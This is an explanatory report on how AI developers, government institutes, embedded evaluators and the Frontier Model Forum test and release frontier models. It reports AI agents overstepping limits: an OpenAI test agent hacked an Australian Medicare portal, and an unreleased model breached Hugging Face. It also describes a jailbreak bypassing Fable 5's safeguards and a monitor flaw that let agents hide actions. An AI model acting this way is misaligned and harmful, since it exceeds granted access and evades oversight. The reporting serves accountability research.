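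Academics and policy researchers supported the statement but did not sign it as authors. VentureBeat listed Anthropic, Google Cloud, a Stanford research centre and Georgetown University's policy research centre CSET among the supporters. OpenAI's *Best Practices For Deploying Language Models* called the principles preliminary and invited other organisations to join.

The three companies said they had drawn the principles from their experience of providing models as a service, so following them probably would not have required any of the three to change a release. The principles also suited their business, since a company that publishes its weights can no longer enforce filters, limit use or approve applications. The companies hoped the principles would help open developers too, but did not explain how. They did not specify how dangerous a model must be before a company should withhold it,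 or ask for outside testing before release.

The Partnership on AI's *Guidance for Safe Foundation Model Deployment* (2023) covered outside testing and limits on release. The Partnership on AI (2023) announced it in London on October 24, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit, and said that experts from Meta, Microsoft, universities and civil society had helped develop it. Anyone could comment until January 15, 2024. A provider enters the kind of model and the kind of release on a website and receives a list drawn from 22 guidelines. The list is longer for more capable models and wider access.

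Before developing a frontier model, the provider discloses how it plans to test the model and manage the risks. Before release, it runs its own tests, gives outside researchers access, has people attack the model to find its failures, and shares what they find. It also publishes a "key ingredient list", the test results and the model's known limitations. It should keep the release staged or restricted until it has demonstrated adequate safeguards. After release, it monitors use and reports incidents.

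This is much closer to a rule about release decisions than the 2022 statement was. Its weak point is the word "demonstrated", because the Partnership did not say who would judge the demonstration. The guidance also placed almost all duties on the company that trains the model. In November 2024, the Partnership on AI (2024) extended it to companies that adapt models, host them or build applications on them. The extension matters most for open weights, since a hosting service can delete its copy of a model.

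There is little sign that companies acted on the guidance where it conflicted with their interests. Anews' *AI firms grow less transparent as models grow more powerful* (2026), summarising Stanford's 2026 AI Index, reports that the most advanced models are now the least transparent and that developers disclose little about how they train them, although the guidance calls for a key ingredient list. Anthropic did restrict Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organisations in 2026, as the guidance recommends, but it said this was to let defenders prepare for the model's hacking ability, and it could have made that decision without the guidance.

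### What developers publish now

Company rules on publishing research have become stricter since 2021, mostly for commercial reasons. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing seven current and former scientists, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). The changes included a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and researchers often had to convince several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing (extracts in Slashdot, *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research*, 2025). One researcher said they could not imagine the company now publishing its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

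Researchers also said that DeepMind had held back work showing Google's models performing worse and work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, according to Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. Findings about a rival's weaknesses are among the information developers most lack when they analyse risks, so a commercial rule can also harm safety. According to a summary by the blogger Joshua Berkowitz, DeepMind replied that the new process tells researchers early which work they can publish, and that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year.

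The Partnership had also recommended early review to find harms. It warned in 2021 that legitimate safety concerns are difficult to distinguish from efforts to protect proprietary technology. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a review is meant to protect the public or a product, because companies rarely publish the details of their review processes.

Start-ups publish even less. A team led by John Ioannidis at Stanford examined 317 AI companies valued at more than $1 billion and found that 166 had never led a research paper, according to Herald Business' *Over half of AI unicorns have published zero research papers*. OpenAI accounted for 39.4% of all citations, more than any other company in the study, but only eight of its roughly 4,500 employees had written five or more of the papers.

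These counts understate what companies make public, because they leave out the blog posts and technical reports in which many now announce their work. 许 (2026), in *超半数AI初创企业从未发表研究论文*, a Chinese news report on the study, quotes Avijit Ghosh of Hugging Face, who thinks the format matters less than whether outsiders get enough code, data or weights to check the result. Hammersley (2026), in *Frontier models, transparency and trust*, describes how Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used a tweet in July 2026 to announce a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing open problem. A tweet was enough because other mathematicians can check a counterexample for themselves, whereas outsiders cannot check a company's account of how it trained or tested a model in the same way.

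The same Chinese report gives two commercial reasons for keeping research secret. Nur Ahmed of the University of Arkansas says that drug companies can patent what they publish, while AI companies gain little from disclosure. Mohamed Abdalla of the University of Alberta cites the transformer as a cautionary example, since Google patented parts of it and nobody pays Google for them. Keeping a method secret for these reasons does not make it safer, because the company can still use it in its next model. Emma Pierson, a Berkeley computer scientist quoted in Roughly Daily, argues that AI research can speed up the development of dangerous models whether or not companies publish it.

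Developers have also tried to limit what other people publish about their models. In October 2026 Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). The companies were worried about trade secrets, whereas OpenAI had cited safety in 2019 when it reserved the right to block its partners' papers on GPT-2.

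## Government institutes and embedded evaluators: outside testing before release

The evaluators whose publications Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to control in 2026 can examine models that are not yet public. Government institutes in the United States and Britain have had such access since at least 2024, usually for a short period before a release. In the autumn of 2026, independent evaluators also began working inside the two companies, where they can study models during training.

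### How a developer lets testers in

An outside test starts with an agreement on what the tester may see, for how long, and what it may publish. In the United States, developers sign these agreements voluntarily. The main government tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which had no permanent legal standing as of May 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

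Outside testers rarely have access for long. According to TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors*, President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 creating a voluntary scheme in which developers offer the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. If a tester finds something worrying on day 25, there is little time left to investigate it or for the developer to fix it.

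Testers also need versions of the model with safeguards reduced or removed, which CAISI says developers frequently provide. In a hypothetical test, a model might answer 4 of 100 dangerous questions with its safeguards on and 70 with them off. The first figure measures how well the trained refusals and filters work, and the second measures what someone could get by bypassing them. Deciding whether to release the model requires both figures, plus an estimate of how hard the safeguards are to bypass.

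The developer normally sees the findings first and in more detail than the public does. It then decides whether to release the model, since neither CAISI nor a non-profit evaluator has the power to forbid it. The US government has other ways to stop a release, and it used them in June 2026.

### The joint test of o1

OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, on December 5, 2024. The US and UK AI Safety Institutes, as both were then called, had already tested it together. The method and main results are in *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, published by NIST, the US standards agency to which the American institute belongs.

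The institutes ran separate but complementary tests of the model's abilities in hacking, biology, and software and AI development. They asked it sets of questions, and usually had another model grade the answers before a person checked them. They also gave it software tools and a task, and let it work until it succeeded or ran out of steps. Scientific experts also watched it work. The National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency helped the American institute with the hacking tests, and the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with the biology tests.

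For comparison, the institutes tested four earlier models: OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, and two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Test | Institute | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 45% | 35% |
| Apprentice-level challenges from a set of 47 | UK | 36% | 46% |
| Improving machine-learning models (100% = the most that humans achieved) | US | 48% | 49% |
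| Software engineering tasks | UK | 50% | 67% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 57% | 58% |

The two hacking tests gave opposite results. On the American set, o1 solved 18 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. Three of the 18 were cryptography problems that no other model had solved, so the one new ability the institutes noted is based on three problems. On the British set, which included 32 privately written challenges, o1 did worse than the best comparison model at apprentice level. NIST warned that the smaller differences might fall within the margin of error.

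The tested version of o1 also had trouble using tools and formatting its output. The institutes adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but NIST cautioned that a version better suited to tools might score higher on many of the tests. The gap in software engineering may therefore reflect o1's trouble with tools more than a lack of skill. If a developer fixes such a fault after testing, it releases a stronger model than the one tested.

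In biology, the American institute found o1 generally comparable to the best of the other models on multiple-choice research questions. It did better when the testers gave it bioinformatics tools, particularly on DNA and protein sequencing. The British institute did not publish its biology findings.

NIST called all the results preliminary because the institutes had limited time and resources, and said the comparisons measured only relative improvement. A score similar to those of models already in use suggests that the release adds little risk, but it doesn't show how dangerous any of the models are. OpenAI faced the same difficulty with GPT-2 when it compared the full model with a version it had released three months earlier.

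OpenAI received the findings before it released o1, and they became public 13 days after the release. NIST did not mention any changes OpenAI made in response, and the results gave the company little reason to make any.

### CAISI and UK AISI in 2026

The American institute became CAISI in June 2025 and kept testing models. On May 5, 2026, it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had signed in 2024 and renegotiated their agreements to match the new administration's priorities. Meta was not among the companies listed. The agreements cover tests before and after release, joint research, and work in classified settings. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Microsoft announced a similar agreement with the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, the renamed British institute), according to Fox Business' *Trump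 admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*.

In June, White House officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the government carried out the executive order, and to take down the May announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISI continued to test models internally. OpenAI was among the companies that defended the centre in talks with officials, while the White House adviser David Sacks warned that overzealous testing by any agency could slow releases.

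The regular assessments had not resumed by November, according to Head Topics' *U.S. AI Safety Center CAISSI Halts Public Research Amid Leadership Void*. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent director. Officials had also asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). In August, the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). It had still not released the text in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

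The centre still puts its name to some published work. In October the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test it developed with the centre, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. It has 600 chemistry questions that could serve either harmless or harmful purposes. About 30 frontier models answered roughly half the questions correctly on average, and the best answered about 67% correctly. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question could be dangerous. DualChem is useful for testing safeguards, but the centre has not published what it finds when it applies such tools to unreleased models. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit based in Berkeley, California, has continued to publish summaries of its own pre-release tests, including those of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus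 5.5 in September.

### When a finding changed a release

An outside finding changed the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5, but only after the model was public. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with the more restricted Mythos 5 and has extra safeguards, including some against helping with cyberattacks. Researchers at Amazon found a way around them. Fable 5 then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban*.

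On June 12, 2026, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals from its most advanced models. The order applied even to foreign-born employees in the United States, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone. It then trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 shutdown ends with tougher safeguards and federal approval* that CAISI evaluated both the original and the new safeguards. The government lifted its restrictions on Fable 5, and Anthropic restored access within about three weeks of the order.

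The new filter also blocks more harmless programming requests. It may not have added much safety, because several less capable models, including GPT-5.5, found the same flaws, and even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 could reproduce the exploit. The institutes compared o1 with less capable models before its release, but the comparison for Fable 5 seems to have come during the shutdown, after the government had acted.

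On June 26 OpenAI announced that, at the government's request, it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of vetted partners, whose details it had shared with the authorities. OpenAI had shown officials what the model could do, but neither side published a finding that explained the request, so outsiders cannot tell whether a test result or a general worry about hacking prompted it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did not object to extensive testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers".

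Developers have attributed other delays to their own concerns. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because the model "didn't quite meet the bar". AP's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (2026) reports that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks and that the company's researchers were worried about unauthorised behaviour. Anthropic delayed its latest model by six weeks in November to strengthen safeguards against unauthorised hacking, according to Johnson's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). Outside testers may have contributed to such decisions without public credit, but there is no good evidence that they did.

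### Evaluators inside the companies

Testing just before release cannot prevent harm that a model does earlier. METR argued this in its January 2025 post *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. The OpenAI model that breached Hugging Face in July 2026 was unreleased. In a September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed permanently placing independent evaluators, such as METR, inside AI companies.

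Embedded evaluators would check that a company follows its safety rules, report incidents and assess the models independently. The law firm Holland & Knight notes that Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom US regulators station inside large banks, and that the arrangement requires no coordination between competitors. Anthropic could therefore commit to it alone. Mint reported that Altman promised to match it by giving evaluators employee-like access.

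METR had already tried versions of this. Beth Barnes founded it in 2022 after three years as a researcher at OpenAI, partly because she thought a neutral body should do such testing, according to TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes how Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access in early 2026 to their most capable internal models and the models' raw written reasoning.

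From July 21 to August 11, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent a researcher into OpenAI to attack the system that monitors its AI agents. The researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some of the technical staff. One flaw they found would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from the monitors. OpenAI said it had patched every vulnerability that affected the safeguards it was using, but the evaluators did not verify the patches, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers gave OpenAI a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what it removed.

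In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The METR employees cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or details of model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR may publicly dispute without revealing what they cover.

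Anthropic is setting up three levels of access for outside evaluators, and METR is the only one at the highest level so far. Evaluators at the middle level will receive less information than METR but, like METR, will be able to publish without Anthropic's approval. Those at the lowest level carry out narrow studies and need Anthropic's permission to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic has also appointed Faculty, an AI company owned by the consultancy Accenture, to test models and safeguards, and was talking to Hugging Face about a role.

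OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, collected the terms:

- **Apollo Research** will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask for redactions to protect confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.
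- **METR** will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by earning rewards for its results. METR had proposed a broader survey.
- **Transluce** will spend six weeks judging the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. It may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
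- **Goodfire** will examine the internal workings of models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and will publish some of what it learns.

thezvi welcomed the choice of evaluators but concluded that the agreements fell short of Altman's promise. The projects are short, the evaluators cannot read OpenAI's internal messages on Slack, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was a central purpose of the original proposal. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher who had recently left OpenAI, described watching outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access that Altman had already promised in public.

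OpenAI calls this a first phase and says it has to balance deep access against security and confidentiality. That concern is reasonable, since evaluators who work with several developers could carry secrets between them. But METR's terms at Anthropic show that a developer can give much wider access and still withhold its most sensitive technical details. OpenAI and Transluce plan a longer study in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions, a question on which outsiders have had almost no evidence.

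### How independent the evaluators are

Developers choose their own evaluators and can decline to work with them again. Nobody can currently make a company accept an evaluator it dislikes. Six companies promised the White House that they would hire external auditors by December 31 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but these pledges are also voluntary.

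Another concern is that Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work, although it has discussed pilots in which non-profits, including METR, would use their own funds, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. Anthropic wants governments or a pooled fund to pay in the long run. Accenture already ran a joint business group with Anthropic under a partnership announced in December 2025. This appears to conflict with an open letter, reported in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, in which a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial dealings with the companies they assess.

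Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) states that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Accenture likewise describes two separate investments of at least $1 billion in AI safety. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* claims that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years, but the companies' announcements do not support this. Anthropic does pay for the evaluators' work, but the $1 billion is not the fee for it.

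The magazine also alleges a personal tie between METR and Anthropic. It reports that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy partly funds METR, and that one of Open Philanthropy's founders, Holden Karnofsky, now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. Given the mistake about Accenture, the claim about METR's donors needs confirmation from METR's own accounts. If the claim is true, the link to Anthropic is real but indirect, and METR's treatment of Anthropic is better evidence of its independence. In May, METR (2026) publicly concluded that the section of an Anthropic risk report on the risks of AI doing AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. The section relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and framing, and thought it provided little evidence about the overall risk. An evaluator under Anthropic's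 control would be unlikely to publish that, although one critical review does not rule out gentler treatment elsewhere.

A financial tie doesn't always stop people from reporting problems. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic when Amazon researchers reported the flaw that led to the Fable 5 shutdown.

Embedding evaluators was partly meant to solve the problem of short testing periods, but it leaves too few people to do the work. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and he expected the six researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. In the same article, John Strand of Black Hills Information Security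 called the arrangement the kind of oversight people had been asking for. Both can be right, since six well-placed people may find serious flaws without being able to rule out others.

No evaluator can block a release. Publishing their findings gives evaluators some leverage, because a company that releases a model despite a critical report has to defend its decision in public. This works only if the report comes out before the decision and contains enough detail for others to judge it. The o1 results appeared after the release, and the OpenAI pilot produced only a summary. A government body with the power to block releases would have more influence, but the Fable 5 order shows that a government can use such power abruptly and before anyone has compared the model with its rivals.

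Public bodies are also poorly placed to replace evaluators chosen by the companies. CAISI receives $10 million a year, much less than its British counterpart. METR alone raised commitments of around $71 million in six months, and Anthropic's planned spending with Accenture averages at least $200 million a year. CAISI's political independence is in doubt too. In April the White House pushed out its new director, Collin Burns, after four days, reportedly over ties to Anthropic, although Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the job. Critics of the centre's new reporting line to the White House fear that officials could alter or suppress findings to favour the industry. Outsiders cannot check whether this is happening as long as the centre publishes no assessments.

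## The Frontier Model Forum: sharing risk information in confidence

An evaluator who finds a flaw in one company's model may not be free to warn another company, because evaluators promise to keep what they see confidential. Developers can warn each other directly, and six of them have agreed to do so through the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded this non-profit in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.

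The Forum has 501(c)(6) status, the US tax category for business associations. According to its *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees, their representatives oversee it, and it does not lobby. It is small, with operating revenue of $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025, according to its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025). Four of the six board members work in policy or public affairs at their companies.

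To join the Frontier Model Forum, a company must show that it can build or deploy frontier models at scale, and must support the Forum financially for at least three years. According to the Forum's *Membership* page, it must also have safety reviews that "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment", though a company could meet this condition even if its reviews had never delayed anything. Neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member, so warnings shared only among members don't reach them.

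The Forum has three mandates, which are to identify best practices and support standards, to advance the science of AI safety, and to help companies, governments and researchers share information. For its work on best practices, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page lists 18 issue briefs and five technical reports between October 2023 and July 2026. Members can ignore this advice, and three of the founders have since planned a separate standards body, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. The information-sharing mandate bears most directly on release decisions.

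### The agreement of March 2025

All six members signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum had spent about a year working out with the companies' experts and lawyers what competitors could tell each other. They also practised by sharing material that the companies were publishing anyway. When Anthropic published several ways to bypass models' safeguards, and when OpenAI published reports on malicious users, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies.

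Sharing is voluntary and limited to serious risks to national security and public safety, such as biological weapons and advanced cyberattacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that undermine a model's safety, security or intended function. One example is a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model so that it ignores its safeguards. Another is data poisoning, in which someone plants harmful material in the data a model learns from.
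- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it. A member might describe a group that is attacking it, the route the group uses, or the technical traces by which others could recognise it.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop a biological weapon, attacking computer systems or acting autonomously.

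The third category matters most to a rival's release decision, but it is also the hardest to share, because an unreleased model's capabilities are a trade secret, while any user might find a jailbreak in a public model. OpenAI announced Astra's hacking ability in September 2026. The agreement would have let it tell the other members earlier, in confidence, but nothing public shows whether it did.

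### Protecting trade secrets

Companies may withhold risk information mainly because sharing it could help a competitor or lead antitrust authorities to suspect them of coordinating their business with rivals. The Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, adds that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear legal liability or penalties from regulators.

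Only Forum members take part in the exchange. The Forum says it has built legal and technical infrastructure for sharing information confidentially while protecting intellectual property and complying with antitrust law. Members may use what they learn for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including testing models, improving defences against known attacks, planning responses to incidents and writing internal safety policies. They may use shared information to generate training data only to close known safety gaps.

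These limits affect how OpenAI could use its "Marginal risk" clause. OpenAI could learn through the Forum some of what it would need to know about a rival's model to invoke the clause, but loosening its own safeguards in response is hard to fit under any of the nine purposes. On that reading, members can use each other's warnings to become more careful, but not to justify relaxing their safeguards.

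The limits are harder to enforce than to write. A researcher who learns that a competitor's unreleased model is unusually good at hacking cannot forget it when a colleague asks how soon their own company should launch its model. The Forum does not explain in its public descriptions who checks that members respect the limits, or what happens to a member that breaks them.

### One warning, from discovery to release

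Suppose Developer A finds a jailbreak that makes its public model write working attack code in 70 of 100 attempts. Developer B plans to release a new model in three weeks. A shares the technique through the Forum, and B tries it on the unreleased model, where it works in 55 of 100 attempts. B improves its filter until the technique works once in 100 attempts, and releases the model ten days late. The table separates the publicly documented steps from what outsiders cannot see.

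| Step | Documented | Not public |
|---|---|---|
| A finds the jailbreak | The agreement covers jailbreaks | How many such findings members keep to themselves |
| A decides to share it | Sharing is voluntary | Whether members expect each other to act within a certain time |
| A sends it to B | Members have shared collections of jailbreaks over a confidential channel | Who receives a warning, how quickly, and whether they learn who sent it |
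| B tests its own model | Members may use shared information in safety tests | Whether anyone has tested an unreleased model this way |
| B applies its own rules | Every member has published a framework for severe risks | How much a rival's warning counts in the judgement |
| B delays the release | Members must have reviews that can delay a release | Whether a shared warning has ever caused a delay |

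The fifth step links the warning to the decision. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) explains that these frameworks set capability levels at which a developer must look more closely or add safeguards. In the example, B delays under its own framework, after running its own tests. A has only supplied a better test, and the two companies never need to discuss a launch date, which would raise antitrust concerns.

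A and B may still disagree about how serious the jailbreak is. The Forum has tried to reduce such disputes with a common scale, set out in *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, which is open for comment until December 21, 2026. The scale rates a jailbreak on the ability it unlocks, the range of tasks it works for, how easy it is for an attacker to use, and how easy it is to find. The Forum is still testing whether different assessors give the same jailbreak similar ratings.

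The four categories closely resemble those in a draft that Anthropic published after restoring access to its model Fable 5. Anthropic's draft adds up four scores to give a level from 0 to 4, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, the level is 0, whatever the other scores would be. In Anthropic's example, a jailbreak that led a model to find the Log4Shell software flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could, would have rated as severe, but it would rate 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

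The rating therefore depends on what other developers have released, as OpenAI's measure of added risk does. That is reasonable for deciding which flaw to fix first, but it also means that a warning can be rated less urgent because a careless competitor has released a model with the same ability. The Amazon researchers' finding about Fable 5 would have scored lower because less capable models could find the same software flaws.

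Outside researchers who report jailbreaks have no comparable channel. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Gleave reports that companies listen but dispute the severity of findings, decide alone when to update their safeguards, and do not guarantee to act. Developers may respond better to a rival's warning, since the rival has already seen the technique work on its own model, but the Forum's agreement is voluntary and the published descriptions mention no duty to act on a warning.

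### What the members say they have done

The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 16, 2026, reported that members had successfully shared information of the kinds covered, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. It said that these had "supported firms' efforts" to make their models safer. By May the Forum went further, saying that sharing had "led to concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". Neither document gives a number, a date, or an example of a safeguard that a company had changed.

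Some secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing a working jailbreak would help attackers. But the Forum could publish how many warnings members sent in a year, how many led a recipient to change something, and how long that took, without revealing any technique. Outsiders could then at least see how much members use the channel.

The Forum has also used shared information to write guidance on how models should respond to dual-use prompts, which could serve harmless or harmful purposes. The guidance covers biology and cyberattacks and comes with sets of test questions. A developer that uses these resources might find before release that its model answers questions its competitors' models refuse. The Forum promised in February to say more about them later in the year.

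Much of the Forum's published guidance comes from other work, such as the meetings on biology it held every two months between members' staff and outside experts. One resulting brief, from May 2025, describes an emerging consensus on when a model's biological abilities call for further tests or stronger safeguards. Another sorts test results into those that can be public, those for trusted experts only, and those a company should keep private. These shared definitions help a developer interpret a rival's published claim that its model is below the danger level.

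The May 2026 brief separates three activities that people often confuse. Information sharing is continuous and preventive, and runs in several directions. Incident reporting is a formal notice, usually required by law, that a company sends to an authority after a defined event. Incident response is containing and repairing the damage, often under time pressure. The Forum argues that near misses belong mainly in voluntary channels, and that companies will share less if doing so can trigger a duty to report. It also wants reporting deadlines to leave enough time for analysis.

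There is a good argument for confidentiality, because a company that expects a fine for every admission will admit little. Confidentiality also suits the members, who would keep control over most of what they disclose. But a government that receives reports only of incidents above some threshold would not see the pattern of near misses known to the companies. The Forum says it is exploring how to share information with governments, but members began by sharing only among themselves.

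### Research paid for by the AI Safety Fund

Some of the Forum's work is not confidential. In late 2023, its founders and several philanthropic donors set up the AI Safety Fund, with about $12 million in total, to pay for independent research. A first round gave $4 million to 12 recipients, and a second gave more than $5.2 million to 11. The second group came from over 100 proposals, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. It includes Apollo Research, which is building monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users or developers, and Morgan State University, which is comparing how people perform cybersecurity work with and without AI tools.

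The fund has paid for some tests that developers can use before a release. SecureBio used a grant from it to write the Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, some with original microscope images, about solving practical problems in virus research. Safety teams, regulators and academics can all use the test, so two companies can compare their models on the same questions. Nemesys Insights wrote about 1,000 prompts that follow the steps of a bacterial attack. As of the 2025 annual report, the prompts were unreleased, pending a review of whether they would help an attacker.

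A good score on test questions does not prove that a model can help a beginner in a laboratory. The Forum and Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that works on pandemic prevention, therefore paid for an experiment, described in the Forum's *Latest from the FMF*, in which novices attempt a laboratory procedure with several steps. One group has a leading AI model and the other has only the internet. The difference between their success rates measures how much the model helps a novice, which OpenAI tries to estimate under its framework. An independent board of biosafety and national security experts reviews the results before publication and decides whether and when to release them.

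The fund has become less independent. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, ran the fund until the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Forum then took over, so an association of developers now manages money for research that may embarrass its members. Several grantees also work for those members. Apollo has evaluators inside OpenAI, and SecureBio and Faculty work with Anthropic. A test such as SecureBio's is less exposed to this problem because other people can run it and check the results.

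### Sharing information against copying

In April 2026 Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to detect companies, especially in China, that copied their models. This is the best-documented use of the Forum's channel outside its own publications, and it also protects its members' revenue. OpenAI confirmed its part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, the Hindustan Times' republication of the report.

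In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers to many questions, giving it much of the stronger model's ability at a fraction of the cost. Companies routinely do this with their own models. The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Adversarial Distillation* (February 2026) concerns copying without permission. It treats this as a safety problem because the copy acquires the abilities without the safeguards. For example, a model trained on a rival's answers may learn to write attack code but learn little about when to refuse.

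The argument is sound, and stronger when the copier releases the weights, but copying would hurt the companies commercially even if every copy had perfect safeguards. US officials have estimated that copying costs American developers billions of dollars a year in profit, according to an unnamed person cited by Bloomberg. The three companies had also not shown how much Chinese models' progress depends on copying. Since the same warnings serve both safety and commercial purposes, outsiders would need to see what the companies exchange to judge which purpose comes first. They could check, for instance, whether members warn each other as readily about a hobbyist's unsafe copy as about a competitor's.

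Even here, sharing remained limited because the companies were unsure what antitrust law allowed, people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg. In June 2026, Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, asked the government for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law. He made the request in *The AI Security Landscape* (Meserole, 2026), written testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives, and added that guidance on copying would be especially valuable. His request suggests that the Forum's lawyers had not completely settled the matter in 2025.

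### The Medicare portal

Sharing information among the Forum's developers does not help a victim who is not a member. On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent in an internal test was looking for information about medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then hacked into a portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses emails and texts tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct what followed.

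OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, after a review of billions of test and training runs. It emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, on September 10, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, where staff noticed it about a day and a half later. They confirmed the flaw on September 15. The government was also slow, as the news took nine days from the email to reach the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute.

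The agent had seen aggregate statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had reached patients' records. The harm was small, but for four weeks OpenAI knew of a flaw in a government system that the system's owner did not know about and that anyone else could have used. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, OpenAI said it spent that time "validating and investigating the facts". Services Australia needed five days from the email to confirm the flaw, which suggests that an early, provisional warning would have been useful.

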